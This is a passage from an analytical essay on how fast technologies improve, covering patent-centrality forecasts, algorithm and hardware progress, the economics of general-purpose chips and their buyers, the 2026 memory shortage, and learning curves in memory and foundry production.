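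These percentages are values of k, so the top rate is k = 2.29, which means a technology becoming nearly ten times better every year. The fastest observed rate in the 30 domains is 0.651. A prediction of 2.29 requires an X of about 0.92, far above the highest value in the data that Triulzi and colleagues used to fit the formula. Electronic computation is the only domain near that range, and the formula's prediction for it was wrong by a factor of three. None of the 30 domains is a software domain, so the formula has never been tested against a measured rate for the kind of technology it ranks highest.

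For this reason the ranking is more believable than the rates. Software domains may well improve faster than most others, since their inventors build on very central patents. But the 229 per cent figure results more from extending an exponential curve beyond its data than from anything about software.

### Why algorithms improve about as fast as hardware

Software does have some measured rates, although not in the patent literature. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that algorithms, the step-by-step methods by which computers solve problems, seem to have improved at roughly the same pace as hardware. He took his examples from a then forthcoming report by the researcher Katja Grace. Three of them give separate gains for the two, which can be converted into annual rates:

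| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | k, hardware | k, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 15 years | 1,000-fold | 43,000-fold | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Sparse linear systems (large sets of equations) | 25 years | 10 thousand-fold | 1 million-fold | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| N-body problem (the motion of many objects under gravity) | 30 years | 10 million-fold | 10 billion-fold | 0.54 | 0.77 |

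In all three, algorithms improved about one and a half times as fast as hardware. Grace found that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess and Go programs. The cases are not a random sample, and people tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot. Even so, the fastest rate here is 0.77, a third of the highest rate that Singh and colleagues predict for software.

Hanson found it odd that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, because they are developed so differently. Huge companies with enormous factories and their own research departments make hardware, while algorithms come from "many small artisans who watch and copy each other". If scale and large budgets were the main reason chips improve fast, it is hard to see why algorithms would keep up without them. A common cause would explain the similarity better, and Hanson considered two. Digital technologies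 might be easier to improve because engineers can reason about them formally, or both fields might depend on better software tools. Hanson also considered that algorithms might drive progress in hardware, or that hardware might drive progress in algorithms, because people have plenty of ideas for better methods but need fast machines to test them.

Hanson thought the last was the most plausible. He later added that people may already have known about some better algorithms that only help on large problems, which older machines could not handle. This led him to a testable prediction. Chips had almost stopped getting faster at sequential steps but were still gaining in how many steps they could do at once, so parallel algorithms should keep improving at the old pace while step-by-step algorithms slow down.

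If Hanson is right, the similarity is an effect of wide use. Hardware improves, and the many people who use it then improve their own methods. That would explain the pace of algorithms but not the pace of chips, unless better algorithms also help chipmakers. Hanson doubted that they help much. They do help with computational lithography and automatic chip layout, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement in chips they account for.

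### Do central technologies receive more knowledge, or do others use them more?

The researchers at MIT suggest two possible reasons why patent centrality is associated with fast improvement. Inventors in a domain that cites central patents may receive more spillovers, because those patents draw on knowledge from many places. Alternatively, the domain's own patents may be central because many other fields build on them, which is a form of wide use.

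The centrality of the patents a domain cites seems to measure what it receives from other domains, while the centrality of its own patents seems to measure what others take from it. Since the centrality of cited patents was the most reliable predictor, spillovers received seem to explain improvement better than use by others. This would also fit the very low correlation for breadth of knowledge, since which knowledge a domain borrows may matter more than how much.

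The two measures have a correlation of 0.96 across the 30 domains in Triulzi and Magee's data, so no statistical test on these domains can separate the two causes.

They move together partly because of how the scores are calculated. If D cites C, every path that ends at C continues to D, so a new patent that cites a central one starts with many paths leading into it, before anyone has cited it. The score also multiplies the number of paths into a patent by the number of paths out of it, so a chip patent could score high because it combines many earlier inventions or because many later inventors built on it. A test to distinguish these two cases would use the two counts separately and leave out paths between patents in the same domain.

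Economists who use centrality also disagree about what it represents. In the model in *Technology Centrality and Value of Innovation*, firms draw on knowledge from several sectors, and inventions in central sectors are more valuable because those sectors receive more spillovers. *Why Britain?*, a study of British and French patents from the Industrial Revolution, instead argues that an economy grows faster when more of its researchers work in central technologies, because those technologies pass more knowledge on to the rest.

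A technology's centrality and its improvement rate may also share a cause, such as how easy the technology is to modify. Benson and Magee compare the knowledge from all fields to a rising sea, much like the shared pool in Basnet and Magee's model, and suggest that domains differ in how well they can use it. A technology that is easy to modify would then improve quickly and also attract long chains of follow-up inventions, each adding paths through the patent network. Centrality would predict improvement rates very well even if technologies did not differ in spillovers or wide use.

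### Does effort matter less than spillovers?

Singh and colleagues argue that spillovers matter more than effort within a domain. If effort drove improvement, they reason, domains with more patents should improve faster. Across their 1,757 domains, however, the number of patents explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in predicted improvement rates.

But they used predicted rates, which depend only on X. If heavy research spending sped up improvement in a domain without making its sources more central, that domain would have the same predicted rate as a neglected domain with the same X. The comparison therefore shows that large domains don't cite more central patents than small ones, but not whether effort makes products better.

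The relevant test, by Benson and Magee, compared observed improvement rates with the number of patents in 28 domains and found no reliable link. But with so few domains, their correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.6. They also allow that patent counts may be a poor measure of effort, and name revenue, research spending, production experience and working hours as alternatives.

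Growth in a field's research effort may matter more than the field's size. In the model by Pichler and colleagues, a field's knowledge grows faster when its research effort grows faster, whatever the size of the field. An old, large and stagnant field could therefore have many patents and a low improvement rate. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) gives some evidence that growth matters. It describes an earlier version of the centrality research, in which the two best predictors were the centrality of cited patents and the yearly growth in the number of a domain's highly cited patents. That growth is probably a sign of rising effort, at least in part. Triulzi and colleagues later settled on centrality alone for the formula, so the 64 per cent may include some of the effect of rising effort.

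### Other explanations for the correlation

Fast improvement could itself make a technology central. As chips became cheaper and better, engineers in other fields started to use them and filed patents that cited chip patents, which created new paths and raised the scores of the older patents. Using the network as it stood a year before each citation keeps later events out of the score, but chips had been improving fast since 1959. The well-connected chip patents that a designer cited in 1990 had gained their connections during three decades of fast improvement.

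Benson and Magee report that their two best measures work almost as well with only patents up to 2001, 12 years before the end of their data, and they take this as a sign of predictive power. The result shows that the measures are stable, but most of the performance series end before 2010, so the earlier patents are mostly being compared with improvement that had already happened. A real forecasting test would compare the rates that Triulzi and colleagues published in 2020 with performance measured after 2015. A technology whose improvement rate changed abruptly would be even better evidence, because one could see whether its centrality changed before or after the rate did.

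Citation habits also affect the results. Ninety-three per cent of the patents on genome sequencing cite something other than patents, mostly scientific articles, compared with 16 per cent of those on electrical telecommunications. Centrality leaves out paths through articles, which may be why the formula predicts less than half of genome sequencing's observed rate of improvement. Firms in electronics might also cite one another's patents more thoroughly than firms in mechanical engineering do. Shuffling the citations and ranking patents by year remove much of the difference between periods, but some of the difference between fields may remain.

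Thirty domains is a small sample for choosing a predictor. Triulzi and colleagues tested some of the more than forty patent measures in Triulzi and Magee's data, choosing them on theoretical grounds. The best of many measures will look better on the domains used to choose it than on new ones. Fitting on random halves guards against a formula that suits only a few domains, but every half comes from the same 30. The fitted slope of 6.16 has a standard error of about 0.9, so a slope of 5 or 7.5 would be compatible with the data. At X = 0.92, that difference alone changes the predicted rate severalfold.

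Benson and Magee estimated that even a perfect theory would explain only 80 to 84 per cent of the variation, because the improvement rates are themselves uncertain. Their estimate rests on subjective guesses about how uncertain each rate is. If it is about right, centrality accounts for more than three quarters of the variation that any theory could explain. I don't know of another single number that predicts improvement this well across technologies as different as corn and computers.

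### Newer work

Recent studies have applied the method more than they have tested it. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (2024) uses centrality to estimate improvement rates for branches of applied and industrial AI, because there was no precise way to measure and compare the performance of different AI methods. The estimates therefore could not be checked against measured rates.

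*Dynamics of knowledge production* (2025) models how likely a hydrogen technology patent is to receive a citation at any given moment. Its results are consistent with stable improvement rates. Centrality had a weaker effect in hydrogen distribution, which the researchers attribute to organisational and market obstacles that slow the spread of inventions. If they are right, a technology can draw on central knowledge and still improve slowly because of the industry around it. But the study models citations, so it adds no new comparison with measured performance.

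In *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, Price and Evans (2025) criticize a related technique that uses path counts to find the single most important chain of citations in a field. They argue that the technique lacks a solid theoretical basis. On more than twenty real networks, they found that it had no advantage over simply taking the longest chain, which gave similar results. Triulzi and colleagues score every patent and don't look for one main chain, so the criticism affects them only indirectly. Price and Evans's results do suggest an easy test of whether the length of the citation chains through a patent predicts improvement as well as the number of paths does.

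The estimates are now sold commercially. According to TechNext's *Quantitative technology decision-making for deep tech*, the MIT spinout has annual improvement rates for more than 150,000 domains, and its published validation study mapped 97.2 per cent of the US patent system. That study is the 2021 journal version of the work by Singh and colleagues. The 97.2 per cent is the share of patents the method covers. The method's accuracy still depends on the 30 domains with measured rates, only four of which have an X above 0.645.

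## How many kinds of users pay for better chips, and what happens when they part ways

Researchers cannot use patent centrality to separate the knowledge that chipmakers receive from the use that others make of chips, because the two measures rise and fall together. But sales records provide other evidence of wide use, since they show who paid for each generation of chips.

### A model of chips and their users

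The standard model comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in a journal in 1995). They call a technology general-purpose if many sectors use it, it has a lot of room to improve, and improving it makes its users' own innovation more productive. Their main examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors.

In the model, a chipmaker decides how good to make its chips, and each sector that uses chips decides how much to innovate. Better chips make innovation more profitable for these sectors. A hearing-aid maker, for example, gains little from designing a smaller case until the electronics inside it shrink. Sectors that innovate buy more chips, which gives the chipmaker more reason to improve them again.

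Chipmakers and the sectors that use chips each invest too little because they count only their own gains. A chipmaker can charge for only part of what users gain from a better chip. When a sector innovates, part of the profit goes to the chipmaker. Its innovation also enlarges the chip market, which helps bring better chips to every other sector, but those sectors don't pay it for this benefit.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose each sector's gain from chips is z·T, where z is chip quality and T is the sector's own technology level. Reaching T costs the sector T²/2, reaching z costs the chipmaker z³/3, and the price of chips splits each sector's gain equally between the sector and the chipmaker.

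1. Each sector raises T until a further unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives T = z/2.
2. With ten sectors, the chipmaker's half of the gains is 5zT. It raises z until a further unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives z² = 5T.
3. Together, these give z = 2.5 and T = 1.25.

A single owner of the chipmaker and all ten sectors would choose T = z and z² = 10T, so both would be 10. Separate owners reach only a quarter of that chip quality (z) and an eighth of that level of user technology (T). If an eleventh sector starts using chips, z rises to 2.75 and the profit of each of the original ten rises by 21 per cent. The new sector ignores that benefit when it decides whether to join.

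In this example, chip quality is proportional to the number of sectors. For quality to double every 1.9 years, as the number of transistors on a processor does, the number of sectors would have to double at the same rate. Other cost assumptions would change the proportion, but a large market of constant size would still pay for good chips without making them improve exponentially. For wide use to cause exponential improvement, either something such as miniaturisation must keep improvement cheap or new buyers must keep entering the market.

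Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also study a version in which chipmakers and the firms that use their chips take turns innovating. Progress is slower if either side has trouble predicting what the other will do. Getting started is also hard, because nobody designs products around chips that barely work, and chipmakers have no reason to improve chips that nobody uses.

### Who bought chips, and when

The US government gave integrated circuits their first market. In the figures that economists usually cite, its military and space programmes bought all of US production in 1962, which was worth about $4 million at about $50 per circuit. Guidance computers for Minuteman missiles and the Apollo spacecraft had to be small and light, so their builders would pay prices that offices would not.

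By 1968 the average price of an integrated circuit had fallen to $2.33, partly because chipmakers had gained experience in production. The government's share was down to 37 per cent of a market worth about $312 million. Its purchases had grown almost thirtyfold, to around $115 million, but other buyers' purchases had grown much faster. Computer makers were the largest of these buyers. By the end of the 1960s they bought roughly two fifths of US integrated circuits, many for mainframes, the large machines companies used for payroll and accounts.

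A calculator then led to a much wider market. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip that would do exactly what its new calculator needed. Intel instead designed a processor that could run any program, and supplied the calculator's functions as software. The result was the Intel 4004 of 1971, which Thompson and Spanuth (2018) describe in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* as the first commercial chip to hold a complete general processor. Later buyers could adapt such a chip to a new use by writing a program instead of paying for a new design.

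Personal computers (PCs) became the main use of such processors. PC sales grew by an average of 9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, and more than two billion PCs were in use by 2018. Intel, which sold most of the processors in them, spent $183 billion on research and new factories in about a decade. By 2017 people were buying five times as many smartphones as PCs.

Sales to all these buyers together grew more slowly than the cost of building factories. Thompson and Spanuth report that the cost of a leading-edge factory, including process development, rose by about 13 per cent a year from 2001 to 2014, whereas chip sales grew by about 5 per cent a year from 1996 to 2016. The number of firms making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by the mid-2010s, and the remaining firms made up the difference by spreading their costs over a larger share of the market. Their shares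 can't keep growing for long with so few firms left.

### How gamers paid for AI's first hardware

Video games are the clearest case of one group of users paying for hardware that another group needed. Games and AI both require many calculations at once. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel general processor that does 28 calculations in parallel with an Nvidia graphics processor that does 3,584. The Nvidia chip runs at only about a third of the speed, so it is worse at tasks in which each step depends on the last, but it is much better at tasks that can be split up.

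Almost every computer had a graphics processor by the early 2000s, but few scientists used one, because they had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that removed this obstacle and worked on the company's ordinary gaming cards. Programmers then adapted software for physics, weather and finance. In Nvidia's own tests, such programs ran 5 to 35 times as fast as on general processors.

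The most important use came in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest. Its error rate was 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best entry the year before. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers. Most researchers had lost interest in large networks because they needed too much computing. AlexNet's developers trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards.

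Those researchers could not have paid for such a chip themselves. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a specialised chip made with the best technology of 2018 had a fixed cost of about $80 million. Ten million gamers could cover that by paying $8 each, but a thousand AI researchers would have had to pay $80,000 each.

Two failures from the same period show what the mass market and the programming tools each contributed. ClearSpeed made highly parallel chips for technical computing but had no mass market, and it sold so few that it had to downsize after three years. IBM, Sony and Toshiba had a mass market for their Cell processor, which Sony used in the PlayStation 3 from 2006, but Cell was so difficult to program that they discontinued the line after three years. Gamers' money was not enough without tools that let other users innovate, as we would expect from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.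 Nvidia sold to both gamers and these other users, so it stood to gain from new uses and had a reason to pay for the tools.

For some years afterwards, games still brought in most of the money. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2017, they accounted for about $4.1 billion of its $6.9 billion revenue, and data centres for about $0.8 billion. In the three months to October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, or about 93 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Everything else, including games, brought in about $8.2 billion.

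The market has therefore become narrower in one sense, because Nvidia's income now depends on the investment plans of a few firms. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, attributes $60.1 billion of the quarter's sales, just over half, to hyperscale customers, the companies that run the largest data centres. People still use the AI in those data centres for all sorts of work.

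### Do customers or sources of knowledge drive invention?

The history of buyers shows where the money came from, but not how much it sped up improvement, because better chips also attracted buyers. To separate the two effects, Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, studied 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, linking them by the goods they sell to one another and the patents they cite. An industry's customers and its sources of knowledge are usually different industries, so their effects can be compared.

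Hötte tested what predicts how much an industry patents five years later. Patenting in the industries it cites predicted this, although the link became weak when the test included every other factor. Neither growth in the industry's own sales nor growth among its customers predicted it. An industry's output also rose after the industries it cites had patented more. These results favour spillovers over wide use, and they match the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that the fields a technology cites matter more than the fields that cite it.

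Chips may be an exception. Hötte found signs that demand and knowledge drove growth together in industries that patent a lot relative to their sales, or whose patents are central in the citation network, though the evidence for demand was weak even there. Semiconductors almost certainly belong to both groups. They ranked third among the 307 industries by patents in 1977–82 and first in 1987–92.

Other features of the study could hide an effect of demand. It covers only manufacturing in the United States, so it leaves out sales to the armed forces, banks, telephone companies, cloud providers and households, as well as to electronics factories in Asia. It also looks for patents that follow a rise in sales, but chipmakers plan years ahead, as the industry's roadmaps show, and do much of their research on a new generation before anyone can buy it. Research that responds to expected demand would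 come too early for this test.

Hötte used older values of the data to keep an industry's own history from distorting the estimates, but the reported checks suggest that these values were not fully suitable. The main findings about knowledge and demand mostly held up with other methods. In an earlier study of firms that Hötte cites, the economist Adam Jaffe could not separate the effects of knowledge and demand on productivity growth.

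Hötte's rankings suggest that knowledge about semiconductors grew before their market did. Semiconductors were already among the leaders in patents around 1980 but entered the ten largest industries by output only in 1997–2002. By 2007–12 they were the largest, with about 40 times the output of an average industry. Part of this rise comes from the improvement itself, because adjusting output for falling prices makes cheaper computing count as more output. Even so, another study Hötte cites found a similar order in the chemical industry, where breakthroughs opened up markets that then paid for further small improvements. If chips followed the same path, demand helps explain why fast improvement lasted for decades, but not why it began.

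### When a user gains by leaving

A general-purpose technology can also lose its users to more specialised versions. Thompson and Spanuth illustrate this with the electric motor. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton Beach offered a separate motor for $11.50 that people could attach to appliances they already had. Manufacturers now fit a different motor to each product, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 in a blender. Most appliances might share one design if the separate motor had become much better and cheaper every year, but it improved too slowly.

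Thompson and Spanuth think that computers stayed general-purpose for so long because their performance per dollar rose so fast. Wide use paid for better chips, but if they are right, fast improvement also kept users on the same kind of chip.

A user who considers switching from general chips to a specialised one must weigh an immediate gain in speed against the future progress of general chips. If general chips improve by 48 per cent a year, they take about six years to catch up with a specialised chip that is ten times as fast. At 8 per cent a year, they take about thirty. The specialised chip also costs more, because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it.

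Thompson and Spanuth suppose that a user either buys one specialised chip or spends the same money on a series of general chips, each of which lasts four years. If the money would last T years, the specialised chip does more work in total when

speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

Here r is the logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement of general chips. T is longer when fewer buyers share the design cost, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate at $30 million for an older generation of technology. The table gives the smallest number of chips for which specialisation pays.

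| Speed-up from the specialised chip | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The two rates come from US government price data for 2000–04 and 2008–13, and economists dispute how large the slowdown was. If the data are right, a use that needs about 80,000 chips once had to run 100 times faster on a specialized chip to justify designing one, but now has to run only twice as fast.

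The smallest numbers in the table are not realistic. With only 15,000 buyers, each specialised chip costs about $2,050 to design and make, compared with $100 for a general one, so the calculation assumes buyers keep the specialised chip for about 80 years. The direction of the result doesn't depend on this assumption, because slower progress in general chips makes any lead the specialised chip has last longer.

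The cost of rewriting software deters some users from switching chips. Thompson and Spanuth assume that rewriting a program for a new chip costs $11 a line, so switching costs about $1 million more for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million more for one the size of Microsoft Office. Once users have left, the same cost discourages them from coming back.

Google moved some of its computing off general-purpose chips after calculating in 2013 that it would have to double its data centres if people used its voice search for three minutes a day. It designed its own chip for neural networks, at a cost that experts put in the tens of millions of dollars, and described the gain in performance as equal to seven years of Moore's law. Phone makers have also shifted toward specialized processors, and by 2018 general processors took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip.

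Each time a user leaves for specialized chips, the maker of general chips must spread its fixed costs over fewer sales, so it raises prices or brings out new generations more slowly. In 2016 Intel lengthened the time between generations from two years to three. When general chips improve more slowly, the next user can justify leaving for a smaller speed-up. Thompson and Spanuth call this the fragmenting cycle, and expect it to leave some uses with fast-improving chips of their own and others with general chips that hardly improve.

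Part of their forecast has turned out wrong. They calculated that, if costs and sales followed their trends, the market would support only one maker of the most advanced chips by some point between 2026 and 2032. Many of the people they interviewed doubted that shrinking chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation would be profitable. Chipmakers now produce 3- and 2-nanometre chips, largely because the market grew much faster than 5 per cent a year. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 equals about a third of the chip industry's $343 billion revenue for all of 2016. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's size, because its sales include memory and other parts that it buys from suppliers.

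Thompson and Spanuth also expected specialised chips to use older, cheaper technology, so their buyers would stop paying for miniaturisation. But AI chips use processes at or near the leading edge. Although their buyers have moved away from general processors, they still help pay for the factories, lithography machines and materials that makers of general processors need.

### What AI chips give back

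Other users can also adopt technology that AI chips have made common, such as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips and connects them vertically, so a processor can read data much faster than from ordinary memory. Advanced packaging places these stacks next to the processor on a shared piece of silicon. The Nvidia processor in Thompson and Spanuth's comparison uses both and moves 732 gigabytes of data a second, compared with 76.8 for the Intel processor.

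Neither technology began with AI. AMD put high-bandwidth memory on a graphics card for gamers in 2015, and Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, had used this kind of packaging a few years earlier. Both were rare until AI created the demand for factories to make them in large volumes. Other kinds of computing can use them too. Fujitsu built high-bandwidth memory into the general-purpose processor of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was the world's fastest in 2020, and Intel released a server processor with it in 2023. Gamers have also benefited, because Nvidia's gaming cards have included circuits for AI calculations since 2018, and games use them to sharpen coarse images.

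The benefits are uneven. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's processors improved considerably more slowly on the 64-bit numbers that scientists often need than on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Thompson and Spanuth predicted this split, but here it occurs within a single line of chips. Someone who uses a laptop for letters and spreadsheets gains little from faster memory of this kind. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the recent progress in general processors came from AI revenue, so it is still unknown whether AI buyers contribute more than the common market lost when they left.

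### Competition for memory in 2026

High-bandwidth memory also takes factory space away from other products. It is a form of DRAM, made by the same companies on the same kind of silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops. Micron, one of the three largest makers, has said that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory.

In late 2025 memory became scarce. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, describes the December 2026 forecast of the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory that stores photos and files. IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and by a further 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. It expects these changes in the number of devices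 sold:

| Device | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 | Units in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | −14% | −12.6% | 953 million |
| Personal computers | −13.9% | −11.2% | 227 million |

Fewer than a billion smartphones would be the lowest total since 2012, and 227 million personal computers the lowest since 2005.

The cause is the price of memory. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, IDC, August 2026) reported that memory costs had risen by more than 300 per cent in a year, which means they had more than quadrupled. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DRAM fell at a long-run rate of 0.45 a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase cancels about three years of progress for anyone who has to buy memory at the current price. The technology has not got worse, and prices could fall again quickly once supply catches up.

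People who buy cheap phones lose the most. Phone makers sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, sales of phones under $100 were almost 60 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Popal and colleagues. In the forecast for 2027, sales of iPhones, which cost more, fall by only 2.8 per cent, compared with 15.8 per cent for Android phones.

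In February, IDC (2026) expected smartphone sales to grow by 1.9 per cent in 2027, but it has since lowered that estimate several times. The direction for 2026 is much more certain than the figures for 2027.

The shortage exposes an assumption in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, that a chipmaker can supply any number of chips at the same cost per chip. Under this assumption, a new group of users can only help the others. It describes knowledge well, since a better design or process can serve any number of buyers. But a wafer that becomes memory for a data centre can't also become memory for a phone. New users therefore raise prices for existing users at first, and benefit them only later, if the extra revenue pays for more factories and better chips.

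Large buyers can also reserve capacity in advance. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These commitments make it safer for suppliers to build new factories, much as the government's orders did in the 1960s, but they leave less capacity for companies that cannot commit as much.

High prices should eventually bring new supply, but Gangwar reports that memory makers will probably direct new capacity to AI and servers first, and that other buyers will get relief only in the second half of 2028. Phone buyers will keep paying for chips in the meantime. IDC expects smartphone revenue to rise by 1.9 per cent in 2027, to $650 billion, even though it expects about 137 million fewer phones to be sold than in 2026.

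## What chipmakers learn by producing in volume

Wide use funds research and factories, and it also raises output. Chipmakers may learn from the higher output, because making ten million memory chips exposes faults that would never appear in a run of ten thousand. If this learning is large, each new group of buyers makes chips cheaper by adding to output.

### Wright's law and the yield of a factory

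In 1936 Theodore Wright conjectured that the cost of building a given aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number built so far. Economists now apply Wright's law to many other products:

c = c₀ · Z^(−w)

Here c is unit cost, Z is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), c₀ is the cost of the first unit and w is the learning exponent. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), and the learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling. A learning rate of 20 per cent means that 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is about 0.32.

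Suppose a chip costs $10 when the factory has made a million of them, and the cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. The chip costs $8 at two million, $6.40 at four million and $1.07 at about a billion, after ten doublings. The first doubling takes another million chips and saves $2 a chip, while the tenth takes another 512 million and saves 27 cents a chip.

Most learning in a chip factory raises yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as many as 90 per cent of chips fail early in a product's life and that fewer than 10 per cent may fail later. Processing a wafer costs much the same however many of its chips work, so raising yield from 10 to 90 per cent cuts the cost of a working chip to about a ninth. Ten doublings of cumulative output at a 20 per cent learning rate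 would cut it by about as much. Further gains in yield can reduce the remaining cost by at most a tenth.

Engineers raise yield by tracing failed chips back to the production step that spoiled them. IBM made its 64-kilobit memory chip at plants in Germany and the United States, and its engineers raised the yield at both by regularly comparing the causes of failure. Producing in volume gives engineers more failures to learn from, but they still have to study them. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields, and finds that a firm loses some of the knowledge when it moves a new process away from the site where it was developed.

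### Memory chips from 1974 to 1992

For years the semiconductor industry quoted a learning rate of 28 per cent. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 US government study, which had only compared average chip prices with cumulative output from 1964 to 1975. The figure therefore also reflected other causes of falling prices, such as growing competition.

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly sales of DRAM by 32 firms, covering seven generations from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits per chip. They had no data on firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share, assuming that firms with larger shares charge larger markups. Under their assumptions about demand, a lone seller charges 2.25 times its cost, while each of 18 equal sellers charges about 1.03 times its cost. Going from one seller to 18 would therefore cut the price by more than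 half, even if learning did not lower anyone's costs.

They then defined a firm's experience as

E = own output + α · (output of other firms in the same country) + γ · (output of firms in other countries)

where all the outputs are cumulative. If α and γ are 0, firms learn only from their own production. If both are 1, every firm learns equally from every chip made anywhere.

The learning rate averaged 20 per cent, and α averaged 0.28. The average γ was 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's. But the rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as the firm had. If each rival chip counts as 0.3 of a firm's own, a firm that had made 10 million of the world's 100 million chips would have the equivalent of 37 million chips of experience, 27 million of it from other firms.

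Irwin and Klenow found no measurable difference between what a US firm learned from a Japanese rival and what it learned from an American one. Japanese firms did not learn faster than others, although many people had claimed they did during the trade disputes of the 1980s. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge passed between firms. Some of it may have moved through joint ventures, hiring or favours between engineers, in which case the firms gave something in return for part of it.

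The most important finding for long-run progress is that experience with one generation of memory clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases, from 4 to 16 kilobits and from 256 kilobits to 1 megabit. Seven firms entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without having sold the previous generation, while five firms left it. Since a generation lasted three to five years, most of what firms learned soon lost its value. A later study of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found that learning was strongest early in a generation's life, and that estimates of learning fall once researchers allow for firms making several products at once.

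### Foundries from 2004 to 2019

Many chips now come from foundries, factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) studied foundries in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, using a survey in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for firms without their own factories, and leaves out memory. It gives only the country of each foundry, so the researchers treated each country as one supplier. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for the United States.

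Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues measured experience much as Irwin and Klenow did, but added a term for a foundry's output in other technologies, such as older chips with wider lines. Their estimates of the learning rate have changed a great deal between versions. The table compares the first version, as summarised in NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), with the slides for *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2025) and the revised paper of February 2026.

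| Version | Learning only from own output in the same technology | Also from own output in other technologies | Also from foundries in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (prices to 2015) | 3.4% | 4.7% | no rate in the summary |
| October 2025 (prices to 2019) | 10% | 12% | 44% |
| February 2026 (prices to 2019) | 4.5% | 12.4% | 22.3% |

The 2024 version estimated far less learning than the industry believed, and the 2026 version's estimate is back near Irwin and Klenow's 20 per cent. The 44 per cent estimate had a confidence interval of 21 to 60 per cent, and the 22.3 per cent estimate has one of 16 to 28. Part of the change probably comes from new estimates of how readily buyers switch between foundries, which determine how much of the price the researchers count as cost.

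The learning rate rises from left to right because of how latecomers set prices. When Taiwan and Japan began making chips with 90-nanometre lines, their prices started high and fell fast. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. China therefore seems to have learned very little if foundries learn only from their own output, but if they also learn from foreign output, it had already learned a lot before it made its first wafer. Lower wages or subsidies could also explain China's low entry price. The researchers allowed for wages and for constant subsidies in each country, but could not rule out subsidies that China paid only at the start.

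In the latest version of their paper, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign wafer in the same technology. A wafer it makes in another technology teaches it a little under a fifth as much as one it makes in the same technology. Foreign output is often more than seven times a foundry's own, so most of its experience may still come from abroad. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that chip designers and equipment makers such as ASML carry the knowledge, since they work with foundries in several countries. They also acknowledge that the estimated effect of foreign output may include better machines, which would be a spillover from suppliers rather than from production experience.

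Measuring learning by wafer prices could also make it look smaller than it is. Buyers and foundries share the risk of bad chips, and one TSMC contract guaranteed a yield of at least 65 per cent on the first 300 wafers. If yield then rises from 65 to 90 per cent, the buyer gets more working chips from each wafer, but the wafer price stays the same.

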